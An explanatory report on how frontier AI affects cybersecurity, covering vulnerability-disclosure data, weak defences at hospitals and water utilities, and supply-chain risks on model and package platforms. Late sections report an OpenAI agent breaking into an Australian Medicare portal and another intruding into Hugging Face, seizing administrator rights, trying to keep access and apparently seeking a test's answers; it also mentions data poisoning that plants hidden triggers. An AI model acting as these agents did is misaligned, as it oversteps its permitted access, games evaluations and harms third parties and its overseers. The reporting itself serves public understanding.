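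The experts think AI could make defence continuous in the longer term. Many organisations now test their systems occasionally and patch on a schedule. AI tools could instead search for flaws, fix them, watch for intruders and respond to incidents all the time, using a shared, up-to-date picture of the network. Defenders can see more of their own systems than outsiders can, so this might give them an advantage that attackers would struggle to copy. Paul England, a co-author, called the longer-term outlook "cautiously optimistic" in Galvin and described the main task as shortening the time between the two periods.

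The experts give no date for the change and say it depends on investment and coordination. Potter, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, reached a similar view before Mythos existed. They found that attackers already used AI widely, while defenders rarely used it, especially to repair flaws and deploy fixes. The specialists they surveyed expected AI to keep favouring attackers, but by a gradually narrowing margin. Digital Watch's *UK's NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats* reports that Horne, the head of Britain's NCSC, also thinks the long-term effect could be positive if technology suppliers use the new tools themselves.

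These are judgements based on largely the same facts. Without an accepted measure of AI's cyber abilities, it will also be hard to tell when the advantage has shifted.

### Thirteen firms with early access

Project Glasswing allows a partial test because some firms received a much stronger model that others could not get. Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, studied 13 firms with access: the 11 outside launch partners, Anthropic, and IBM, which joined in May 2026.

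His main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and the router maker Tenda. Anthropic's terms have barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models since September 2025, so none of them could join. The terms also bar Russian firms, but the nine in his sample had only ten flaws in total, and including them doesn't change the result. He also uses 26 large firms from outside China as a check, but only up to May, because some of them may have gained access after that.

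The method compares growth rates. Suppose a firm with access went from 30 disclosures a month to 90, while firms without access went from 10 to 15. The second group grew by half, so the first firm would have been expected to reach 45 without the model. It reached twice that, and the method credits access with the doubling. Mosk applied this to public records for the six months before and after April 2026, with these results:

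| Outcome for the 13 firms | Compared with Chinese firms | Compared with 26 large non-Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed | Up about 120% | Up about 40% |
| High-impact flaws disclosed | Up about 150% | Not reported |
| Share exploited within one month | Down 0.9 points, from 1.4% | No reliable change |
| Share exploited within three months | No reliable change | Down 1.2 points, from 1.9% |
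| Share already exploited when disclosed | Down about 70% | Down about 60% |
| Number exploited | Too few Chinese cases | No reliable change |

The rise of about 120% amounts to roughly 36 extra disclosures per firm each month. This estimate gives every firm similar weight, although the change varied widely between firms. Microsoft went from about 100 disclosures a month before the launch to 592 between June and September, and Google from 70 to 671, while the Linux Foundation barely changed. An alternative estimate that gives more weight to the busiest firms puts the overall increase at about threefold.

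The additional flaws were not mostly trivial. "High impact" only means above the median for potential damage, a lower bar than "critical", but flaws that a stranger could exploit over the internet without a password also roughly doubled. So did flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as the missing permission check in the hospital booking program. The median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the entry fell from 75 days to 22, so the firms were not simply clearing out old reports.

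### How much of the rise came from Mythos?

Access to Mythos probably caused much of the increase, but perhaps not all of it. The clearest evidence of its effect is that credited finds by the firms' own security teams rose from about four per firm each month to 32. Those finds account for only about a third of the increase, however. Reports from unaffiliated individuals also rose, from 11 to 33, although outside researchers had no access to Mythos. Many of them were presumably using the better public models.

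Those public models may also have helped the 13 firms. Chinese firms also could not use Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. When Mosk allows for a separate change starting in February, the increase he attributes to Mythos falls to about 63%. That estimate may be too low, because the launch partners were already using Mythos in March, and the adjustment counts that month's rise as part of the earlier change.

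The comparison with the 26 large non-Chinese firms gives an increase of only 40%. It is less precise and covers just the first two months after the launch, before most of the rise. Still, these firms are more like Microsoft and Google than a Chinese router maker is. One of them, Oracle, went from 28 disclosures a month before the launch to 719 between June and September. Anthropic did not publicly name the organisations it added in June, so outsiders can't tell whether Oracle had Mythos by then.

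### Repair kept pace, for the flaws on record

A surge of findings could have slowed the firms' repairs. Mosk checked this with records from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' reports to software makers and publishes each flaw once a fix is out. The firms with access became no slower than other makers, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. The security teams behind four Linux distributions had no access, and their median time to ship a fix for one of the 13 firms' published flaws stayed at one day.

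These measures leave out flaws that nobody has yet fixed or disclosed. Anthropic said its partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first month, while the estimated increase in disclosures across all 13 firms was only about 470 a month. The firms may have fixed many of the others without disclosing them, but there could also be a large backlog of unfixed flaws that wouldn't appear in Mosk's results. His finding is therefore compatible with the overload among open-source maintainers, who have far fewer staff than Microsoft.

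The launch also changed where outside researchers looked for flaws. Many of them earn money from bug bounties, which companies pay for valid reports, and the companies' own teams were now finding the same flaws first. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers and teams who had received credit for a flaw in 2024. Those who had worked only on the 13 firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code than researchers with no such history, and about two and a half times as many in code from other non-Chinese makers. They had not given up, since they were just as likely to be active in any given month.

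This could spread some of the benefit to firms without Mythos, but the effect may be smaller than it sounds. For researchers who had worked mostly on the 13 firms' code, the drop amounts to about one report every two years, and part of it may continue a decline that began in 2025. Outside reports to the 13 firms rose overall, because many new researchers arrived as the earlier specialists moved elsewhere.

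### A smaller share, but the same number

The most encouraging result, the fall in the share of disclosed flaws that attackers used, doesn't necessarily mean that attackers used fewer flaws. Suppose the firms disclosed 400 flaws a month before the launch and 1,200 a month after it, and attackers used six a month in both periods. The share would fall from 1.5% to 0.5%.

This is roughly what happened. Both before and after the launch, the 13 firms disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers used within three months. The fall of about 70% in the zero-day share has a similar explanation, and does not mean that attackers lost 70% of their zero-days. Companies discover many zero-days by catching an attack in progress. A model finds flaws by reading code instead, so thousands of these finds lower the zero-day share even if attackers carry on as before.

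The steady number is partly good news, because publishing a flaw also tells attackers about it. The additional flaws looked as dangerous as earlier ones on a standard score that predicts exploitation. The number of flaws with publicly available exploit code rose by about two-thirds relative to the large non-Chinese firms, but attackers did not detectably use more of them. Mosk thinks attackers have limited capacity and choose the most profitable flaws from a long list.

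If that is right, removing flaws from the list does little immediate good, because attackers were not going to use most of them. It becomes more valuable if AI lets attackers use more of them. Glasswing's work so far may mainly protect against attackers better equipped than those of 2026.

Fewer zero-days would be stronger evidence that defenders are finding flaws before attackers do, but Mosk found no decline. It may be too early to see one, because attackers had developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September before Mythos was available. A decline would also be hard to detect because the 13 firms have only about four zero-days a month, or 24 in six months. Chance alone could easily move that total by five in either direction, so a real drop of a quarter might look like random variation.

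The finding that the number of exploited flaws "did not change" has the same problem. Mosk estimates that exploitation within three months was about a third lower after the launch, relative to the large non-Chinese firms, but the margin of error runs from roughly 70% lower to 40% higher. For exploitation within one month, the estimate is about 10% higher. The data make a doubling unlikely, but they are consistent with a smaller increase, no change or a large decrease.

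VulnCheck's figures differ somewhat, showing the number of exploited flaws doubling in 2026 across all software. The two sets of figures can both be true if most of the extra exploitation hit products from other makers, as expected if early access protected the firms that had it. But the figures can't establish this, because VulnCheck's cover later months and aren't limited to flaws that attackers used soon after disclosure.

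### How far the results carry

Anthropic chose the 13 firms, which include some of the largest and best-staffed software makers in the world. A company with three programmers might get much less from the same model. The Chinese firms were much smaller on average. They had access to Chinese AI models, so the study estimates the benefit of Mythos over weaker AI tools, not over no AI.

Chinese firms also work under different disclosure rules. Since 2021 they have had to report flaws to a government ministry within two days, and the rules restrict what they can share abroad. If the authorities had started holding back more flaws in April, the American firms' increase would have looked larger than it was. Mosk found no sign of this. Chinese disclosures rose from 157 a month to 193, and the share published through bodies independent of the firms hardly changed.

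The comparison is weakest for attacks. When attackers exploit a flaw in a Chinese product, the first public evidence typically appears 175 days after disclosure, compared with the day of disclosure for the 13 firms. During the main study period, only eight flaws in Chinese products were known to have been exploited within three months, compared with 59 at the 13 firms. A few more or fewer cases could noticeably change the result, and Mosk calls the fall in the share exploited "suggestive rather than established".

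The study also covers a period when attackers, as far as anyone knows, did not have Mythos. It shows what happens when only defenders get a better tool, which is the easy case for them. In the example of the program with 100 flaws, this corresponds to the months when the maker finds more flaws and the attacker still finds 10.

Finally, Mosk could see when a software maker released a fix but not when customers installed it. In his data, a flaw in Microsoft's software counts as fixed once Microsoft releases a patch, even if a hospital using that software hasn't installed it.

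## Why are hospitals, water utilities and other essential services weakly protected?

Many essential services lack cheap, well-known protections, such as replacing factory-set passwords or requiring a second proof of identity at login. This is partly because their equipment is old and their security teams are small. Many also got by without better protection because criminals did not find them worth attacking. The evidence is best for American water utilities, because government auditors have examined many of them. Much of the evidence on hospitals, power companies and local governments comes from investigations of break-ins.

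### Why a pump controller runs for decades

Water utilities run their pumps with operational technology. A small industrial computer reads the level in a tank and switches a pump on or off. A supervisory system, usually called SCADA, lets one operator watch and control many sites from one screen.

A pump's controller often stays in service as long as the pump, which can be 20 years or more, while an office laptop may last five. Installing an update means stopping the pump, and an engineer then has to check that it still starts and stops at the right levels. If the controller has worked without trouble for 15 years, updating it can look riskier than leaving it alone.

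Many old controllers were built without any check on who was sending a command, because their designers assumed that only people inside the building could reach them. Utilities later connected the controllers to the internet so that staff and contractors could adjust them without driving to each site. In May 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, testified that such connections expose critical systems to intruders. It also cited ageing infrastructure and a shortage of workers, according to WaterISAC's *GAO Report* (2026).

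Some utilities may not know that their controllers are online. Udinmwen (2026), in *42% of security flaws found across US water equipment have no fix*, reports that hundreds of controllers were open to the internet and that contractors may have connected most of them without the utilities realising. The 42% figure in the title comes from a security vendor, which has an interest in alarming figures, but it is plausible for machines this old.

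### Water utilities

In October 2024 the Office of Inspector General at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the agency responsible for the water sector's security, scanned the public-facing networks of 1,062 drinking water systems that each served at least 50,000 people. The office's *Management Implication Report* (2024) found critical or high-risk weaknesses in 97 of them (9%), which served about 26.6 million people. Another 211 had less serious weaknesses.

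The scan looked for weaknesses visible from outside, without trying to break in. It could not show whether an intruder who got in would reach the pumps, and some of the weaknesses it scored concerned email. It also covered only large systems. Most of America's roughly 152,000 public water systems are small and have less money for security.

EPA inspectors found that more than 70% of the water systems they visited did not comply with a 2018 law on risk assessments and emergency plans. That figure mostly measures planning and paperwork, and the inspected systems may not be typical. The inspectors also found more direct evidence of weak security. Some utilities had never changed default passwords, some used one login for all staff, and some had not removed former employees' access.

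Attackers have already exploited such gaps. In November 2023 a group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard took over a controller at a pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The utility had to run the station by hand, though the water supply was unaffected. US agencies found that the group was getting into controllers of this type through default passwords.

A larger wave followed in late July 2026, when attackers targeted the operational technology of more than 30 water systems in Minnesota (McLaughlin, 2026, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*). By 6 August they had targeted systems in at least a dozen states, and officials suspected hackers backed by Iran (CBS News, *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*). Such attacks usually disrupt a utility without cutting off the water. In recent years, dozens of utilities have had to take systems offline,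 operate manually or suspend billing, according to The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Cyber Threats Put Water Systems at Risk* (2026).

Regulation has done little to close the gaps. In March 2023 the EPA told states to include cybersecurity in their regular inspections of water systems. Three states and two water associations sued, and the agency withdrew the instruction that October. In August 2024 GAO was still recommending that the EPA assess the risk to the sector as a whole. After the Minnesota attacks, the National Association of Water Companies renewed its call for stronger federal standards (Westerling, *Minnesota Water System Attacks Prompt NAWC Call For Stronger Cybersecurity Standards*). The association's members are private companies, which can probably meet such standards more easily than a small town can.

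### Hospitals

Hospitals have the same problem with old equipment, since a scanner can outlast the software that runs it. In a 2023 US health department review, 96% of hospitals said they used outdated systems or software with known vulnerabilities. One old machine was enough for a hospital to count, so the figure is less alarming than it sounds. In January 2025 the department proposed requiring most health organisations to use encryption and a second login check. It put the first-year cost at about $9 billion, which suggests that many of them were far from meeting the standard.

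Experts at a security conference in August blamed health care's weak cybersecurity on regulatory failures, tight funding and mergers (Geller, 2026, *Experts say healthcare faces cybersecurity crisis*). By November, health-care security teams were too stretched to track the AI tools their colleagues had adopted (Geller, 2026, *Healthcare firms fail to monitor AI tools*).

Lack of money does not explain every case. In February 2024 criminals used stolen login details to break into Change Healthcare, which processes a large share of America's medical payments. Its owner, UnitedHealth, is one of the country's largest companies, yet the entry point had no second login check, according to the chief executive's testimony to Congress. UnitedHealth paid a ransom of $22 million. Many hospitals and pharmacies went weeks without normal payments, and the breach affected about 190 million people.

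Attacks can also harm patients. When criminals disabled Synnovis, a blood-testing company, in June 2024, London hospitals postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments. One of the hospital trusts later confirmed that the long wait for a blood test result had contributed to a patient's death.

More recent attacks have been smaller. On 26 October 2026 the University of New Mexico's health system, which has the state's only top-level trauma centre, sent ambulances elsewhere for about two hours and suspended outpatient surgery for the day. Staff got a phone alert telling them to unplug their computers, and systems began to come back that afternoon (Greig (2026), in *University of New Mexico hospital diverts ambulances after cyberattack*). Because the recovery was so quick, the incident is as much evidence of good preparation as of weak defences.

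A small hospital in Falls City, Nebraska, fared worse in a cyberattack the same month. It diverted critical patients, worked on paper, and had to replace its computers and network, according to DysruptionHub's *Cyberattack diverts critical patients from Community Medical Center in Nebraska* (2026).

### Power and industry

Electricity companies are better protected on the whole, partly because regulators make them spend on security. In the United States, mandatory security standards cover the high-voltage grid but generally not the local networks that carry power to homes. Congressional auditors warned in 2021 that those local networks were increasingly at risk.

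Small generators can be weak points too. On 29 December 2025, attackers struck about 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. Poland's national incident-response team found that the farms' remote-access devices did not require a second login check and that some control equipment still had default passwords. The attackers damaged controllers and cut the farms' communications with the grid operator, but the farms kept generating electricity and the heating stayed on.

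In manufacturing, the cost of a cyberattack comes mainly from lost production. An attack at the end of August 2025 stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that estimates losses from major incidents, put the cost to the economy at £1.9 billion, shared among more than 5,000 organisations. Many of these were suppliers and dealers that had no influence over the carmaker's security.

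### Local government

A town hall holds tax, housing and social-care records, and it pays for security from the same budget as road repairs. In February 2024 criminals disabled about 80% of the computer network of Hamilton, a Canadian city of more than half a million people. The city refused to pay a ransom of about C$18.5 million and had spent almost as much on its response and recovery by mid-2025. Its insurer rejected the claim because the city had not finished adding a second login check.

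Britain's data-protection regulator found similar lapses at Hackney, a London council that criminals attacked in 2020. The council had not installed a patch on all its devices and had left a weak password on a disused account.

National governments can pay more but still struggle to find staff. Britain's National Audit Office reported in January 2025 that one in three cyber security roles in central government was vacant or filled by temporary staff. It also counted at least 228 outdated systems.

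### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal AI agent, running without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. On 19 June the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent read both public and non-public files there.

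The portal had a serious flaw that let an outsider run commands on its server without an account or password. The known harm was small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed (SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026)). The agent's failure at the Institute suggests that some Australian systems were better protected. However, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that the incident may have compromised three other government systems.

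OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of past agent runs, but did not tell the Australians until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. It emailed an address for tips from the public, and staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, first saw the message almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

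Services Australia could have read its email sooner, but OpenAI caused most of the delay. The agency apparently did not detect the intrusion on its own, so a stealthier intruder might have gone unnoticed for longer. Anyone else who found the flaw that summer could presumably have exploited it.

### When attacking the weak did not pay

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* contrasts big technology companies with "trailing-edge organizations", which have long got by despite relying on old software, understaffing their security teams and installing patches slowly. There are many of them. In a British government survey that the paper cites, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing updates within two weeks, 40% used a second login check, and 19% had trained staff in security in the past year.

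The paper argues that these organisations were safe partly because there were more weak targets than skilled attackers, and the attackers chose the targets most likely to pay. AI could change this, as an invented example shows. Suppose a criminal has a 10% chance of getting $50,000 from a small clinic, so an attempt brings in $5,000 on average. If an attempt takes $20,000 of skilled labour, the criminal loses $15,000 on average and leaves the clinic alone. If AI cuts the cost to $200, the criminal earns $4,800 on average.

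The clinic's defences are the same in both cases. At $20,000 an attempt, the criminal needs a 40% chance of success to break even, but at $200 a 0.4% chance is enough, so the clinic could improve its security a great deal and still be worth attacking.

Trailing-edge organisations may also be slow to react. If a clinic gets through a year without a serious attack, its managers see no reason to raise the security budget, and according to the paper, many such organisations will probably invest only after they have suffered substantial damage. Even those that have been warned may not act. Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, knew from an audit that it needed automatic patching and a full list of its systems. It had not acted on this by 2017, when it overlooked one old server while installing an urgent patch. Attackers used that server to steal records on about 148 million people.

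AI could have helped Equifax by keeping its list of systems up to date. But the paper points out that every organisation's network is different, so somebody has to adapt such tools to each one and pay to run them. A company with too few security staff will find that hard.

### What still limits attackers

The $50,000 in the example assumes that every successful break-in brings in money. If only one victim in four pays, the average profit from a $200 attempt falls from $4,800 to $1,050. If each attempt also carries a one in 1,000 chance of arrest, and the criminal would pay $1 million to avoid arrest, the average falls by another $1,000, to $50. The risk of arrest hardly affected the decision when an attempt cost $20,000, but it can determine whether a $200 attempt is worthwhile.

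Attackers have difficulty collecting ransoms. The WannaCry attack of 2017 locked hundreds of thousands of computers, including many in British hospitals, and caused more than $4 billion in losses. By the paper's figures, victims sent the attackers only about $250,000, or roughly 6 cents for every $1,000 of damage. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that ransom payments worldwide fell from $1.25 billion in 2023 to $814 million in 2024. In July 2025 the British government said it would ban public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure from paying ransoms.

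Arrest is a weaker limit, because many criminals live in countries that will not extradite them. According to the paper, AI is also likely to make attackers harder to identify. Investigators look for reused tools, working hours and personal habits, but an AI agent can write new tools and work around the clock.

Some attackers may hold back because they fear that a major attack on infrastructure would provoke a government response. The paper argues that this restraint probably won't last, because it would be harder to coordinate among more attackers and because attackers can't always foresee the damage they will cause. The gang behind the 2021 Colonial Pipeline attack said it had not meant to disrupt society, but the shutdown caused fuel shortages in the eastern United States.

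This arithmetic doesn't apply to governments, which don't need their attacks to make a profit. If Iran was behind the attacks on American water systems, it considered those utilities worth attacking however little money they had. The trailing-edge argument therefore applies mainly to ordinary crime. The evidence for it so far is mixed. Criminals have used AI to attack many poorly protected networks cheaply, but by early November experts had not seen a matching rise in total harm.

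### Help for small operators

Since the start of 2025, the United States has cut its broadest support for small operators and added several narrower programmes. The largest cut was to the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which sends warnings and gives technical help to state and local governments.

| Support | For whom | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center | State and local governments | Federal funding ended in September 2025, and members now pay |
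| State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program | State and local governments | The 2021 infrastructure law provided $300 million for 2024, $100 million for 2025 and nothing for later years |
| EPA security checks | Water systems | EPA found flaws at 277 systems in 2025 and worked to fix them |
| Water Watch Center | Mainly rural water utilities | Opened in August 2026, and more than 100 systems had contacted it by late November |
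| Federal pilot programme | Rural hospitals | Began offering free help in October 2026 |

The new programmes reach few operators. The EPA's 277 systems, reported in Water Online's *EPA Actions Help Safeguard Water Systems From Cyberattacks* (2026), are about one in 550 of the country's public water systems. The Water Watch Center has heard from fewer than one in 1,000, based on figures in Teale's *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help* (2026). But it had been open for only about three months, and its clients are among the country's most vulnerable operators, according to Geller's *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help* (2026). The hospital programme, described in Geller's *US launches program to deliver free cybersecurity help to rural hospitals* (2026), is too new to judge.

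Grants for water security are also small. EPA (2026) mentions just over $9 million for midsize and large systems, and this money has to cover protection against extreme weather too. A Senate bill would authorise new grants and help utilities join WaterISAC, the sector's warning centre, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Much larger sums are available for water infrastructure in general, but how much of that money goes to security is unknown. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Use of Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act Funds* (2026) examined $3.8 billion allocated to drinking water for 2022 and 2023, which states could spend on cybersecurity, fences or cameras as well as ordinary waterworks. The auditors searched the states' plans for words that would indicate security projects and found some, but they could not add up the amounts because the EPA does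 not require states to report them. When a plan contained no such words, they couldn't tell whether the state was doing no security work or just hadn't described it. Security spending from a new fund may be just as hard to track.

### The attacks that did not come

Warnings about cyberattacks on infrastructure have a poor record. In 2012 Leon Panetta, then the US defence secretary, warned of a possible "cyber Pearl Harbor" that would cause physical destruction and loss of life. Nothing on that scale has happened since. Thomas Rid, a scholar of security and technology, argued the same year that cyber war had never taken place and probably never would. He expected spying, sabotage and subversion instead, and most of what followed fits that description.

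The best-known cyberattacks on power grids were in Ukraine, and the outages were brief. In December 2015 about 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours, until engineers restored it by hand. Some alarming cases have turned out to be doubtful. In 2021 officials in Oldsmar, Florida, announced that a hacker had tried to poison the town's water. Two years later the former city manager said an employee had probably caused the incident by mistake.

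Three things help keep such attacks rare. An attacker who wants to damage a plant has to understand its particular machinery, staff can often run the plant by hand while they repair the computers, and a government that causes a blackout abroad risks retaliation. AI may help attackers understand the machinery, but it does less to prevent manual operation or reduce the risk of retaliation.

Attackers may have access to essential systems even if they haven't damaged them. US agencies said in February 2024 that Chinese state hackers had maintained access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years. The agencies believed the hackers were preparing to disrupt services in a future crisis. A count of past blackouts can't measure that danger. It also misses the disruption that hospitals already face routinely. American health-care organisations reported 249 ransomware attacks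 to the FBI in 2023 and 238 in 2024.

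## How well protected are the platforms that distribute AI models and code?

The biggest platforms for downloading AI models, datasets or code packages are probably more secure than most hospitals, but not secure enough for the number of people who depend on them. In July 2026 an AI agent attacked one of them, Hugging Face, for four and a half days and gained administrator rights over several groups of its servers. Customers came to little harm, largely because the agent was looking for something else.

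### Ready-made code and ready-made models

The company that sells the hospital booking program would write some of it and download other parts, such as a calendar, a login page and an encryption routine, as *packages* published by other programmers. Programmers who use JavaScript, the main language of web pages, mostly get their packages from a site called npm, while those who use Python, the main language of AI research, mostly use a site called PyPI. Packages usually need other packages, which the computer downloads automatically, so a company that picks 12 may end up with 400.

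Hugging Face does a similar job for AI. Someone who wants to transcribe speech or summarise letters can download a trained model there instead of paying to train one. *Hugging Face*, a background note on the OECD's AI website, describes it as a central repository for sharing models, datasets and the measures researchers use to score them.

According to Hugging Face (2026), the site had 13 million users in 2025 and hosted over 2 million public models and half a million public datasets. The npm registry has more than 3 million packages. PyPI answered about 2.56 trillion requests in 2025, according to the Python Software Foundation, the nonprofit that runs it. Most of those requests were automated, since a company's computers may fetch the same package every time a programmer changes a line of code. No one knows how many people use software built from these packages, but they must include nearly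 everyone with a phone.

The platforms face two dangers. Almost anyone can open an account and publish a file, so some files are harmful. An intruder could also break into the platform and alter files that people already trust. Either can lead to a *supply-chain attack*, which reaches many victims by corrupting something they all download or depend on. An attacker who uploads a new file has to get people to download it, whereas a corrupted update to a popular package goes to its existing users.

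### Why a model file can contain a program

Many AI tools save trained models with pickle, Python's usual way of storing data. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the model's data, which is mostly a long list of numbers, and the computer follows those instructions when it opens the file. The instructions can include any command that Python can run. Tech Jacks Solutions notes that a malicious model can therefore run an attacker's code as soon as a developer loads it.

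Datasets can carry the same risk. Some come with a small program that reads the data, or with a settings file that other software uses to find and arrange the data. Software that doesn't check those settings carefully enough can run an attacker's commands.

Safer formats leave out the instructions. Hugging Face developed one called safetensors, which holds only the numbers and a short description of their size and order. The security firm Trail of Bits examined it in 2023 and found no flaw that would let a file run code. Many popular models now use it, but plenty of older ones still exist only as pickle files. A safe format also doesn't protect users who run a separate program included in the same download.

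A safe file format also cannot protect against a model that someone has trained to misbehave, because the fault is in the numbers that make up the model, which the format delivers intact. In October 2025 Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 doctored documents in the training data were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models of several sizes. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, so the experiment provides little evidence about more harmful behaviour.

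### What scanners miss

Hugging Face scans uploads for known malware and for suspicious instructions in pickle files. By April 2025 Protect AI, one of the companies that do the scanning, had flagged about 51,700 of 1.41 million model repositories, or 3.7%. A flag means a file could do something risky, which is often true of harmless files too. Deleting every flagged file would remove a lot of legitimate work, so Hugging Face mostly warns users and lets them decide.

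Scanners also miss some harmful models. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two on Hugging Face that the platform's scanner had not flagged. Their files were packed in an unusual way and partly broken, so the scanner failed to read them properly, but a computer loading them would still have run the harmful code before reaching the broken part.

A harmless-looking program can also fetch its harmful part from another website after the user starts it. A scanner that examines only the uploaded files will find a download command, which thousands of legitimate programs also contain. Running each upload in isolation and watching what it does would catch more of these programs, but it costs more than reading the file, and some malware does nothing harmful when it detects that it is being monitored.

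### The fake OpenAI tool

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a free tool that removes personal details from documents. Attackers then copied its description to Hugging Face under the similar name Open-OSS/privacy-filter. The security company HiddenLayer found the fake on 7 May and described it in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026).

The description differed from OpenAI's mainly by telling users to run an included program. On a Windows computer, the program secretly downloaded malware that took screenshots and collected saved passwords, browser sessions, cryptocurrency wallets and access keys. A thief can use a stolen browser session to get into an account without a password or a second login check. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run the program to wipe the computer and change every password stored on it.

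The fake reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending projects, with about 244,000 recorded downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks the attackers almost certainly inflated both numbers. All but 10 of the accounts that liked it had names that followed one of two automatic patterns, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. The downloads would have been just as easy to fake, because one ordinary computer could manage the average rate of fewer than four a second over 18 hours.

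The number of real victims is therefore unknown and could be a tiny fraction of 244,000. Some people probably did run the program, since its place at the top of a popular list would have drawn attention to it. Hugging Face removed the fake after HiddenLayer reported it. HiddenLayer also found six similar uploads from another account, dated 24 April, so the attackers had probably been on the site for nearly two weeks.

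HiddenLayer sells protection for AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in finding such cases. But it gave enough technical detail for others to check this one, and Hugging Face confirmed that the upload broke its rules.

### One maintainer's password

A recent attack through the code registry npm began with a deceptive email. On 8 September 2025 Aikido Security, a company that monitors npm, noticed harmful new versions of 18 packages that together had more than 2 billion downloads a week. The packages included chalk, which colours the text that programs print, and debug, which helps programmers record what a program is doing.

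Their maintainer, Josh Junon, confirmed that he had entered his login details on a fake npm site after an email told him to renew his two-factor authentication. The attackers used his account to add code that redirected cryptocurrency payments made in a web browser. The harmful versions were available for about two hours. The cloud-security company Wiz estimated that in that time they reached one in ten of the cloud systems it monitors.

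Public estimates of the thieves' earnings range from about $50 to about $1,000. Attackers with the same access could have done far more harm by going after passwords or hospital records, and they might have gone unnoticed for longer.

A week later a worm, a program that spreads by itself, appeared on npm. It stole login details from developers who installed an infected package, then published infected versions of the packages those developers maintained. CISA, the US civilian cyber agency, counted more than 500 affected packages. GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary that runs npm, removed them and announced stronger login checks for publishers, along with access keys that expire within days.

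Stronger login checks help because companies depend on so many package maintainers. Suppose the booking program uses 400 packages, each with its own maintainer, and each maintainer has a 0.1% chance of losing control of an account in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is 33% (1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰). If stronger checks cut each maintainer's risk by 90%, that chance falls to about 4%, at no expense to the company.

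Some attackers may also move between platforms. HiddenLayer found that the fake OpenAI tool shared a web address with malware from an earlier npm campaign. It describes the two as "possibly linked", and that caution is reasonable because different criminals sometimes rent the same equipment.

### The July break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its production systems, the computers that run the live site (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). It did not yet know who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruder was a combination of its own models, whose hacking skills it had been testing internally. Hugging Face published a detailed account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July.

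The responders recovered about 17,600 of the agent's actions. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks them down by day.

| Day in July 2026 | Actions recovered | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 | 3,779 | Preparation, mostly outside Hugging Face |
| Friday 10 | 1,135 | Looking for ways in |
| Saturday 11 | 7,677 | Spreading through groups of servers |
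| Sunday 12 | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and source code |
| Monday 13 | 1,130 | Copying data and trying to keep access, until the security team cut it off |

About two-thirds of the actions came on the Saturday and Sunday. On the Saturday the agent averaged one action every 11 seconds for the whole day, a pace no human intruder could have kept up.

The agent got in through the system that processes datasets on Hugging Face, which automatically opens uploaded datasets so that visitors can preview and search them. The agent supplied datasets that first made this system reveal private files and later made it run the agent's commands. The machines that processed strangers' uploads also held the company's secrets, such as passwords and access keys.

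The agent used those secrets to reach other systems. One of the secrets belonged to a shared account that, through a setup error, had administrator rights over several groups of servers. noze considers this mistake more useful to the agent than all the previously unknown flaws it used. The agent could eventually reach 181 devices on Hugging Face's private network and gained permission to change some of the company's source code.

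The OpenAI agent obtained little by comparison. According to a summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content it accessed was five datasets that appeared to contain challenges and solutions from two tests of hacking ability. It had apparently inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test it was taking. It also read some records of searches on the site.

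Hugging Face found no changes to public models, datasets or applications. Its published software matched the expected digital fingerprints, and a review of the source code found no unauthorised changes. The company also used network records to rule out bulk copying from an internal database that the agent had read. These findings are the company's own, and noze noted that no independent investigator had yet confirmed them. But the company named the data involved and described its mistakes at length, which makes its account more credible than a typical breach notice.

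### An alert that woke nobody

Several of Hugging Face's security tools detected unusual activity during the attack. The company uses a language model to sort its alerts, and the model linked these ones but did not rate them urgent enough to wake the response team in time, according to Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Hack was Cheap Persistence at Work*.

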